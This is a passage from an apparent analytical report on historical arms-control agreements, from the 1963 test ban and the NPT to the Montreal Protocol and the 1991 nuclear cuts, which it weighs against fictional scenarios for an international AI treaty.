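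Khrushchev may also have found a ban easier to accept because he had just finished a large round of atmospheric tests. He told Kennedy in September 1962 that he was still conducting them, and by the following July he had the results.

Historians disagree about how important the treaty was and what caused it. Burr and Montford see a public health success that concealed a deeper failure to agree on a complete ban. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether it was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tension between the two blocs. Events in Moscow give that idea some support. Khrushchev wanted to pair the treaty with a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the Western envoys gave the proposal only lip service. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that West Germany feared such a pact would raise East Germany's standing and make reunification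 less likely. If Khrushchev's offer was sincere, the crisis may have made possible a broader settlement than the West pursued. But West Germany, an important ally, had strong reasons to resist one, and it might not have lasted after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

### Crises and the agreements that followed

One treaty after one crisis is weak evidence that crises produce treaties. The table lists six confrontations between nuclear or soon-to-be nuclear powers, and any arms agreement the same governments reached in the following two years.

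| Crisis | Main rivals | Arms agreement within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950–1953 | United States and China, with Soviet support for China | None, apart from the armistice's limits on new weapons in Korea |
| U-2 incident, May 1960 | United States and Soviet Union | None, and a test ban that was nearly ready fell through |
| Berlin, summer and autumn 1961 | United States and Soviet Union | Hotline and test ban, both signed after Cuba |
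| Cuba, October 1962 | United States and Soviet Union | Hotline after 8 months, test ban after 9 |
| Border fighting, 1969 | Soviet Union and China | None |
| Nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war, October 1973 | United States and Soviet Union | Limits on the size of underground tests and on anti-missile sites, July 1974 |

The choice of a two-year limit matters a good deal, because a one-year limit would exclude Berlin. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961, and the superpowers signed the test ban 8 days before the second anniversary. Under the two-year limit, both Berlin and Cuba count as leading to the treaty, although Berlin's immediate effect was to end the testing moratorium.

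The 1973 alert is also hard to interpret, because by then Washington and Moscow were negotiating constantly and holding summits almost every year. They would probably have signed something within two years of any event, frightening or not. Testing whether crises help would require comparing the rate of agreement after them with the rate in quieter periods, and there are too few cases of either to do that convincingly. Cuba is the only case here in which leaders explicitly linked the fright to the agreement, and the U-2 crisis destroyed an agreement that was almost ready.

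How a crisis ends may also affect whether it leads to a treaty. After the Cuban crisis, each leader could claim some success and neither had lost territory, whereas the U-2 shootdown forced Eisenhower to admit to spying and Khrushchev to react in front of his own generals. A crisis that humiliates one side could easily make it less willing to sign anything. With so few cases, this is only a guess, but scenario writers who rely on a crisis could consider whether theirs humiliates one side.

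### The six conditions in 1963

*Shared danger* was much greater than in 1946. Both leaders had just faced the possibility of nuclear war, both worried about new nuclear powers, and fallout reached both countries' citizens. Washington thought first of China and Moscow of West Germany, but a test ban seemed to help with each.

The United States still had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union. In 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe had advised Eisenhower that a ban on all tests would leave the Americans ahead. The treaty avoided the problem of *acceptable relative position* by leaving underground tests legal, so the Soviet Union could still try to catch up while the United States tried to stay ahead. Underground tests were more expensive, which gave richer countries an advantage, but not enough of one to deter Moscow.

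The negotiators solved the problem of *tolerable verification* by reducing what they had to verify. They had failed for more than four years to agree on inspectors, and a treaty that left out underground tests needed none. The American planners of 1946 couldn't have done the same without abandoning their plan, which was to control a whole industry that operated mostly indoors and out of sight.

Unlike in 1946, both sides had done extensive groundwork. Soviet and American scientists had worked together in Geneva, diplomats knew each other's arguments well, and the leaders had used a private channel before the crisis. The channel didn't prevent the misunderstanding over inspections.

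In the United States, support for the treaty came partly from public fear of fallout and partly from concessions to the Joint Chiefs. Those concessions committed the government to more underground testing, which helped win the Senate vote. Khrushchev faced military opposition too, and had to defend the treaty against Chinese accusations that he was siding with the Americans.

The Cuban missile crisis was the *triggering crisis*, though the Soviet quarrel with China may have influenced the treaty's date as much. The crisis of 1945 was worse and produced no treaty, so the difference must come from either the other five conditions or how little the 1963 treaty required. The historical record is not enough to separate these explanations, because the governments made the conditions easier to meet by asking for less.

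## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first limits on superpower arsenals

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968. Unlike the 1963 test ban, it dealt directly with the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. It did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals, and Washington and Moscow did not agree on any limit to their missiles until almost four years later.

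### An inspectorate and an Irish proposal

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not turn civilian material into bombs. Unlike Baruch's proposed Authority, the IAEA does not own the plants, and in its early years its inspectors could visit only the places that governments had agreed to open. These limits made the agency easier for Moscow to accept, so a small inspectorate already existed when negotiators needed one.

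Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the "further dissemination" of nuclear weapons on 17 October 1958, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, worked on the subject for four years. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* identifies NATO as his main obstacle. The United States was placing nuclear weapons with its European allies under "dual key" arrangements, which required both an American and an allied officer to release a weapon. Experts in the late 1950s worried far more about these transfers, above all to West Germany, than about poorer countries buying nuclear equipment, according to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021).

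In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved a resolution based on Aiken's draft. It proposed that countries with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the information needed to make them, and that other countries would neither make nor receive them. The core of the treaty was thus written six and a half years before the signing. Negotiators needed that time to settle three questions the resolution had left open: what counted as handing over control, who would inspect whom, and what countries would get in return for giving up the bomb.

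### China's test and a fleet that nobody built

In March 1963 Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. A secret Defense Department memo had just named eight countries that could probably build a bomb within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only three of them did. The memo's estimate of which countries were capable was reasonable, but capability was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb.

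China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Five weeks later William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was urging colleagues to approach the new Soviet leaders about a complete test ban, according to an agency history from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). President Lyndon Johnson also appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to advise him on the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee considered whether the United States should accept more nuclear powers, but in January 1965 it unanimously recommended a much greater effort to stop the spread, including a treaty. It warned that one of Washington's plans might keep the Soviet Union from cooperating. Johnson kept the report secret and did not adopt its programme.

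The plan was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. The Kennedy administration had wanted to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without giving it a bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the Soviet Union and almost all European states opposed the fleet because it might give Germany too large a role.

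The United States submitted its first draft treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later. By then the plan for the fleet was nearly dead because Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to build it, but Washington still wanted a treaty that would permit one. In *Consultations with the FRG*, a memo held at the National Security Archive, the American official Moser (1967) wrote that his government had stood "foursquare" with West Germany on keeping the option open, and had even discouraged Britain from submitting a draft that would have outlawed the fleet. The superpowers therefore kept arguing about the fleet for at least another year, although nobody was building it.

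Foster used Moscow's fear of West Germany getting nuclear weapons to argue for a treaty. He told Soviet negotiators that without one, other countries would go nuclear, and West Germany, which worried them most, would then feel more pressure to do the same.

Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, settled the dispute in the autumn of 1966. The new wording barred a nuclear power from transferring weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance would be a recipient, so this ruled out the fleet. The text did not mention the American weapons already in West Germany, which stayed in American custody while German forces trained to use them in a war. Foster told the West German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials preferred not to make this point too openly to the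 Soviets.

Each superpower gave up something it could easily spare. The Americans lost an option that few allies wanted, and the Soviets stopped objecting to arrangements they could not end. West Germany lost more and heard about it late. On 18 October Rusk decided not to consult Bonn on the wording until he was sure that the Soviets were serious. The superpowers could move faster by leaving out the government their agreement most affected, but American officials then spent much of 1967 answering West German complaints.

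### Matching drafts with a gap in them

The Soviets at first refused to submit a joint draft because the text was incomplete, then agreed after consulting their allies, according to the American intelligence memo *Status of the nonproliferation treaty negotiations* (February 1967). On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet governments separately introduced identical drafts in Geneva that contained no rules on inspection.

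The gap concerned Western Europe, where West Germany, France, Italy and their partners in EURATOM, the European atomic energy community, already inspected one another's nuclear plants and saw no need for outsiders. Moscow had opposed any inspection under the treaty, then accepted it on the condition that IAEA inspectors could also check EURATOM, whose members all belonged to NATO. The eventual compromise let the IAEA verify the work of EURATOM's inspectors.

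The August drafts also lacked an article on nuclear disarmament. Mexico and other non-aligned countries (those in neither bloc) pressed for one, and the superpowers included it in the draft of January 1968. The text was changed further at the UN, and the General Assembly endorsed it on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The Arms Control Association lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as the four opponents.

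The NPT took 9 years and 8 months to form, counting from Ireland's first proposal, or 3 years and 8 months, counting from China's test. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 then stalled American ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in March 1969, under Richard Nixon, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties.

### What each side of the bargain received

The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify and no other country ever can. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. These safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to track nuclear material.

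In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the treaty's non-nuclear members keep the right to use nuclear energy and can expect help with the technology. The nuclear powers promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. That promise has no timetable, and the journalist Fred Kaplan has called it amazing that anyone took it seriously. Non-nuclear governments did get two other safeguards. Members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty, and any party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

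For many countries the most valuable part of the bargain was outside the treaty's text. West Germany and Japan, for example, had less need for a bomb because the United States had already promised to defend them, possibly with nuclear weapons. West German politicians still worried that the treaty might weaken that promise. According to an American analysis at the National Security Archive, their reluctance also had a broader basis, as they did not want to renounce nuclear arms for good without some Soviet movement on German reunification. West Germany did not sign until November 1969, and ratified in 1975.

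Countries without an ally were promised much less protection. In June 1968 the Security Council passed Resolution 255, which welcomed the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any non-nuclear party that faced a nuclear attack. Each of the three could veto any Council action. India abstained, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi kept her country out of the treaty because it faced threats from China and Pakistan. Pakistan refused to join because India had. American allies were more likely to join, but neutral Sweden signed in 1968 and Pakistan, which had defence pacts with Washington, did not.

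Israel has also never joined. France refused to sign but announced that it would behave as if it had, while China denounced the treaty as discriminatory. Both joined in 1992. Argentina and Chile joined in 1995, but Brazil, which wanted to develop nuclear explosives for engineering projects, stayed out until 1998. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Before the treaty was signed, a State Department analyst had warned that a country could follow this route, legally reaching "nuclear pregnancy" as a member and then leaving to build weapons.

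Inspections had a related weakness, because they mainly covered sites declared by governments. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and the IAEA learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each government decides whether to accept it.

It is hard to judge whether the treaty worked. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that up to 15 countries had reasons to seek the bomb, and only five more have built one: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa (which later dismantled its weapons) and North Korea. The analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard think the number would have been much higher without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives it some credit but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.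 This explanation fits the early forecasts well, because they counted countries with the ability and a motive to build a bomb, and most of those countries had decided against it for their own reasons.

The restraint that Kokotajlo sees in the NPT applied only to sharing weapons, which neither superpower much wanted to do anyway. Jackson Wagner's fictional Delhi Accords resemble the NPT more closely than *AI 2040* does, because they suppress advanced AI research outside the superpowers' own programme.

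### Limits on their own missiles

Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number of long-range missiles and bombers in January 1964, when the United States was far ahead. The proposal was still on the Geneva agenda in 1966, according to the agency history from the LBJ Presidential Library, but the Soviet Union had no interest in a freeze that would have made the American lead permanent. In 1965 it had fewer than 300 intercontinental missiles, and the United States had more than 800. The United States stopped at 1,054 in 1967, while the Soviet Union kept building and passed that number around 1970.

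Missile defence also divided the superpowers. The Soviets were building interceptors around Moscow, and American officials feared that each side would answer the other's defences with more missiles. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin replied that defences saved lives and that the two countries should instead limit the weapons that killed people.

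A year later the Soviets agreed to talks, which Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 at the signing of the NPT. That day the American broadcaster Bill Downs argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (1968) that the Soviet generals would never have accepted either the treaty or the talks without confidence in their own strength. He was guessing at the generals' thinking, but the missile counts support his argument. The talks were due to open that autumn, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them too, and they began in Helsinki in November 1969.

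Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, too few to stop a large attack. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers on land and up to 950 on submarines, and the United States with 1,054 and up to 710.

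Those figures favored the Soviet Union, and Senator Henry Jackson got Congress to demand equal numbers in any later treaty. But the agreement did not count bombers, of which the Americans had many more, or warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Parity in 1972 therefore meant that each side had a different advantage, the two roughly cancelled out, and each government could tell its public that it was not behind.

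Both governments could count launchers from space. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs in August 1960, when an aircraft caught a capsule of film as it fell by parachute. In 1967 Johnson told an audience that space photography alone had repaid the cost of the space programme many times over, because it showed him how many missiles the enemy had. Missile silos take months to dig, and submarines that carry missiles spend long periods in shipyards, so satellites had time to photograph them. The 1972 agreements protected this kind of spying, twelve years after the U-2 flight had wrecked the Paris summit. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" or deliberately hide weapons from them.

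Relying on satellites for verification also limited what the agreements could cover. A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. In April 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. The Soviets, who had not yet tested them properly, proposed instead a ban on production that would have allowed testing to continue. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and both went on to add thousands of warheads.

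Parity explains the timing of these agreements better than satellites do. American satellites could count Soviet launchers from the early 1960s, yet Johnson's 1964 proposal failed, and serious talks began only as the Soviet Union caught up. Satellites better explain the content, since negotiators limited what satellites could count. The effects of both are hard to separate from those of other events in the same years. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow, and the Senate split 50 to 50 in 1969 on whether to stop building an American missile defence.

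### The six conditions in two agreements

| Condition | The NPT, 1968 | The 1972 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Strong: both superpowers feared new nuclear powers, and Moscow feared West Germany most | Moderate: a costly race between missiles and defences |
| Acceptable relative position | Present for the superpowers, which kept their lead over everyone else | Present: a Soviet lead in launchers, an American one in bombers and warheads |
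| Tolerable verification | Inspectors, but not in the superpowers' own weapons plants | Satellites, with no inspectors |
| Groundwork | Strong: the IAEA, the 1961 resolution and rival drafts from 1965 | Strong: two and a half years of formal talks |
| Domestic support | The Senate backed a treaty in 1966 without a single vote against | The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 |
| Triggering crisis | Weak: China's test, nearly four years before signature | None |

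The last row is the most relevant to the comparison with fictional treaties. Neither agreement followed a war scare between its main parties. China's nuclear test alarmed Washington and led it to set up a committee, but the American draft ten months later still protected the fleet that Moscow objected to. The one real crisis of these years, in Czechoslovakia, delayed both agreements.

In both entries on verification, neither superpower had to let foreigners into places where it made or kept nuclear weapons. In *AI 2040*, governments admit auditors from their main rival to their most valuable data centres within months. The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted anything similar in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

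### How long the agreements lasted

| Agreement | In effect from | Ended | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | October 1972 | October 1977 | 5 years | Reached its planned end |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | Nearly 30 years | American withdrawal |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31 years | American withdrawal |
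| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15 years | Reached its planned end |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | June 2003 | February 2011 | Nearly 8 years | New START replaced it |
| Iran deal | January 2016 | May 2018 | Just over 2 years | American withdrawal |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 years | Reached its final end date |

Four of these seven agreements lasted longer than the 11 years that the deal in *AI 2040* has to last. This count overstates how often such agreements last, because the table leaves out those that never took effect, such as SALT II and START II. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

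Several arms control agreements ended partly because of countries outside them. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The INF Treaty had eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The Trump administration left it because Russia had deployed a banned type of missile, and also complained that China was free to build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States left the Iran deal, by contrast, because its next president rejected what the last one had agreed. The deal was not a treaty, so he did not have to consult the Senate.

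New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed after Russia invaded Ukraine, which left both countries relying mainly on their own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea, but that his government never formally answered and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia says it will respect the old limits for as long as the United States does.

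The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the current period as the first since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons. Strictly, there was an earlier and longer gap, with no binding cap between the Interim Agreement's expiry in 1977 and START I's entry into force in December 1994. For most of the first decade of that gap, both governments kept roughly to the expired or unratified limits because each expected the other to do the same. Russia's present offer follows that pattern. Such restraint can last for years, but either side can drop it without notice.

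China makes any successor treaty harder to negotiate because it has never accepted limits on its strategic weapons and its arsenal is growing. According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, the Pentagon expects China's stockpile, now in the low 600s, to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States wants the treaty to cover that growth. China says the two larger powers should cut first, much as the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 while it was behind.

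The NPT has outlived all the agreements in the table. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so it continues unless governments leave it, whereas New START ended because nobody acted. NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty, and the latest conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts. By the last, he had dropped an appeal for a successor to New START, a reference to no first use of nuclear weapons, and criticism of growing arsenals.

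The 11th Review Conference failed to reach consensus after a final dispute over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, while the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed to wording about Iran that Washington had insisted on. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, counts this as the third conference to deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that such issues should not dominate future ones. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. That problem is harder to fix with a better agenda, because it goes back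 to the treaty's vague promise of 1968. The treaty still binds its 191 parties, and the next review is due in 2031.

On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would need "very lengthy, meticulous" work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Seven weeks later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

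## Agreements that were reached quickly

Governments have sometimes agreed much faster than they did on nuclear testing or missile limits. Six agreements between 1922 and 2013 are the best historical support for the idea of a quick AI treaty.

| Agreement | Trigger | Earlier groundwork | Time to signature | Scope | Verification | Who bore the cost | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No crisis: the expense of a naval race | Little, and no shared draft | 86 days from the American proposal | Largest warships of five navies | No inspectors | All five navies | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
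| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No crisis: the end of a joint research year | Shared research, 17 months of preparatory talks | 19 months from the American invitation | Military activity on one continent | Inspection anywhere, at any time | Hardly anyone | Still in force |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Reactor accident | IAEA guidelines from the early 1980s | 4½ months from Gorbachev's proposal | Notice of accidents, and help after them | None | Hardly anyone | Still in force |
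| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Ten years of UN work and a framework convention | About 4 years from the first proposal for controls | Eight chemicals | Countries' own reports | Producers and users, mostly in rich countries | Members tightened it repeatedly |
| Bush and Gorbachev's cuts, 1991 | Failed coup in Moscow | Earlier Soviet proposals, the START I talks | No signature: 8 days between the two speeches | Mainly short-range nuclear weapons | None | Both armed forces | Partly carried out, never binding |
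| Syria's chemical disarmament, 2013 | Sarin attack and threat of American air strikes | A global treaty with its own inspectors | 5 days from the Russian proposal | One country's chemical weapons | On-site inspection | Syria | Declared stock destroyed, but chemical attacks continued |

Some of these times depend heavily on the starting date. In 1948 the United States suggested governing Antarctica jointly with the countries that claimed parts of it, so by the strict definition of formation time the Antarctic Treaty took about 11 years. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months if counted from the news of the ozone hole. The Chernobyl conventions were reached quickly whichever starting date is used.

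### Notice and help after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government withheld the news for nearly three days and was widely criticized, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). On 14 May, Gorbachev proposed in a televised speech a system for countries to give prompt warning of nuclear accidents and help each other afterward. The White House complained the same day about his "unfounded charges" against the West but strongly supported prompt reporting (Reagan Library, 1986). The superpowers had agreed on prompt reporting within three weeks of the explosion.

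The IAEA's governing board called for a drafting meeting a week later. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments began signing on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on notification needed only three countries to be bound by it, and it took effect on 27 October. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs 44 and is still not in force.

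Under the notification convention, when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country, the government must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply the data they need to forecast the fallout, such as the amount released, the height of the release and the weather. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and nuclear power sources in satellites. The assistance convention requires less. A country may request help, but each government decides whether it can give any and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Neither convention requires anyone to make a reactor safer or admit an inspector.

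Governments discussed more demanding ideas in the same months but left them out. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, sent to the head of the IAEA, Gorbachev (1986) called for safety recommendations for nuclear plants in all countries and stronger checks on whether governments followed them, including international checks "where appropriate". The Los Angeles Times' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Mess* doubted that the Kremlin would let foreign safety inspectors into its plants. It expected the French and British governments to resist European safety rules, and the American nuclear industry to dislike more regulation. Governments did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy* reported that the great powers also opposed a duty to give notice of fallout from weapons tests. The final text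 lets governments report accidents outside its scope if they wish.

This comparison is useful because the accident, the governments and the forum were the same throughout. The proposals that required little of governments became treaties within five months. Those that would have exposed or constrained the nuclear industry took eight years or failed. The accident brought governments to the table and set the pace, but they could finish because the treaties required little of them.

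The IAEA had also written guidelines after earlier accidents on emergency help and on sharing information about radiation that crosses borders, so the drafters had existing texts to work from. The Soviet government had just been widely accused of hiding an accident, which gave it good reason to champion a duty to report accidents and made it hard for it to oppose one.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the convention, including a few international organisations. Since nobody verifies compliance, the convention works only if governments are honest. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia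 denied responsibility.

### Montreal's modest start

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would break down ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme had a plan of action by 1977 and set up a negotiating group in 1981, according to the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. The group discussed a draft convention in 1982, and the first specific proposal to control CFCs came in 1983.

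In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but contained very little about emissions. They had hoped to add a protocol with real limits but couldn't agree on one. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a 30 per cent cut. Each was in effect asking other countries to copy rules it already had at home.

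In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The drafters did not yet know that CFCs had caused the hole, because research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence that month. The hole probably made governments more willing to agree on limits, but the case for those limits rested on the older theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

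The original protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent and finally by half. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* dates the last step to 1998, and The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) dates it to 1999. The dates differ because the protocol counted in years that ran from July to June. Developing countries that used little could wait another ten years.

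Substitutes for CFCs, often cited to explain the protocol's success, were only partly available when governments signed it. Makers of spray cans could easily switch to other gases, but makers of refrigerators and electronics had no good replacement yet. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could have replacements ready in about five years if it had a commercial reason to develop them. Governments therefore signed knowing that the companies best placed to invent the missing substitutes expected to succeed.

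*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes leading chemical firms such as DuPont and the British company ICI as important in shaping governments' positions. American producers already expected tighter rules at home, and an international agreement would at least bind their European competitors too. These producers had the most power to block the Montreal Protocol in Washington, but they had something to gain from it. The opposition came from officials who disliked regulation in general, and President Reagan overruled them.

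The protocol also had to deal with countries that might refuse to join and take over the business its members gave up, so members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. Staying out meant losing customers and suppliers, and the loss grew with every country that joined. The protocol would bind no one until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC use in 1986, had ratified it, so a government could sign early without fear of being one of the few to bear the cost.

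The 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, since a 50 per cent cut would only have slowed the build-up of harmful chlorine in the atmosphere. But the protocol lets its members speed up cuts in chemicals already on its list without new ratification, while adding chemicals requires a formal amendment. At London in 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones, and at Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Widener Law's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists two more amendments in the 1990s, and a further one in 2016 covers the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs. The deal in *AI 2040* instead begins with a worldwide halt and relaxes it afterwards.

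Verification under the Montreal Protocol is light. Governments report their own production and trade figures, and no inspector checks the factories. But atmospheric measurements can reveal large-scale cheating. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

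The Montreal Protocol was agreed quickly mainly because much of the groundwork was already done. When governments returned to the question of limiting CFCs in December 1986, they already had a convention to which they could attach the limits, a decade of scientific cooperation and a list of failed proposals. They finished in nine months. The low cost to the main producers helped nearly as much. The speed did not depend on one side being weak or the agreement being informal, since rich countries carried most of the burden and the treaty was binding.

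### The cuts of autumn 1991

On 18 August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Gorbachev's reforms detained him in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they were taking power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left US officials wondering who would control the Soviet Union's thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range bombs, shells and mines meant for use on a battlefield or at sea.

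The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I only three weeks before the August 1991 coup attempt, after talks that began in 1982. Another treaty that took as long would have come far too late. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and invited it to take similar steps.

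Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to stand down 503 long-range missiles. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts on successive days in January 1992. The National Security Archive (2016), which published many of the internal records, quotes a description of the exchange as "real disarmament at lightning speed".

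Bush's cuts did not formally depend on the Soviet reply, but their main purpose did, because destroying American shells would not secure Soviet ones. He was betting that Gorbachev would reciprocate, and he prepared carefully. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning and how Bush then telephoned Gorbachev, several allied leaders and Yeltsin before going on television.

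They compare this with Gorbachev's attempt in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked Reagan to do the same. He wrote to Reagan one day and told the public the next, and American officials took it as propaganda. The way he made the offer probably mattered less than what Reagan would have had to give up. Reagan was modernising his nuclear forces and would not abandon his planned missile defences, which a test ban might have hindered. By 1991 both countries had finished their military build-ups and wanted to spend less.

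Most of the weapons that Bush gave up had few defenders. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, had more doubts. His staff thought that weapons stationed abroad reassured allies, but NATO members were themselves pressing for their withdrawal. A Soviet official calculated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis, though many senior officials still suspected a trick, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. The Soviet government also considered scrapping its nuclear bombers altogether, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

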